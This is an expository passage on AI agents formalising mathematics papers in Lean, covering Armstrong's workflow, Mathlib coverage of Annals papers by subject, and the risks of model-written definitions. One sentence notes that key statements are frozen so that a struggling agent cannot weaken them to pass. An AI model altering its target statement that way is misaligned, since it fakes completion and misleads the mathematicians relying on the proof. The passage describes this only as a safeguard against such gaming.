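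Individual mathematicians can now formalise papers too. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that formalising a 145-page paper took about 36 hours and produced 270,000 lines of Lean. Armstrong recommends at least one $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both, and runs up to 12 agents at once on a server with many processors. The most important statements are written first and then "frozen", so that an agent struggling with a proof cannot make it easier by changing the statement.

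The remaining human work is mostly reading. Taylor, who had little programming experience, found that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that a model had formalised his papers correctly. This assumes that the reader knows the mathematics and that someone has already checked the definitions the statement uses.

Mathlib does not have those definitions for every field. Browning and colleagues considered all 207 papers that the *Annals* had published from 2020 to mid-2026, and rated how hard it would be to state each main theorem on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated 74 papers 4 or 5 and formalised none of them. Coverage varied widely by subject:

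| Subject | Papers | Statements formalised |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 |
| Topological and Lie groups | 16 | 0 |

Theorems in symplectic geometry are often impossible even to state with Mathlib alone. Abouzaid's question about smoothing surfaces comes from that field.

A model can write the missing definitions itself. Armstrong's projects include several major theorems about the Navier–Stokes equations, even though few recent *Annals* papers on differential equations were easy to state. But a new definition may omit a condition or add an extra one, so somebody has to read it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation, but fear that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage if done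 badly.
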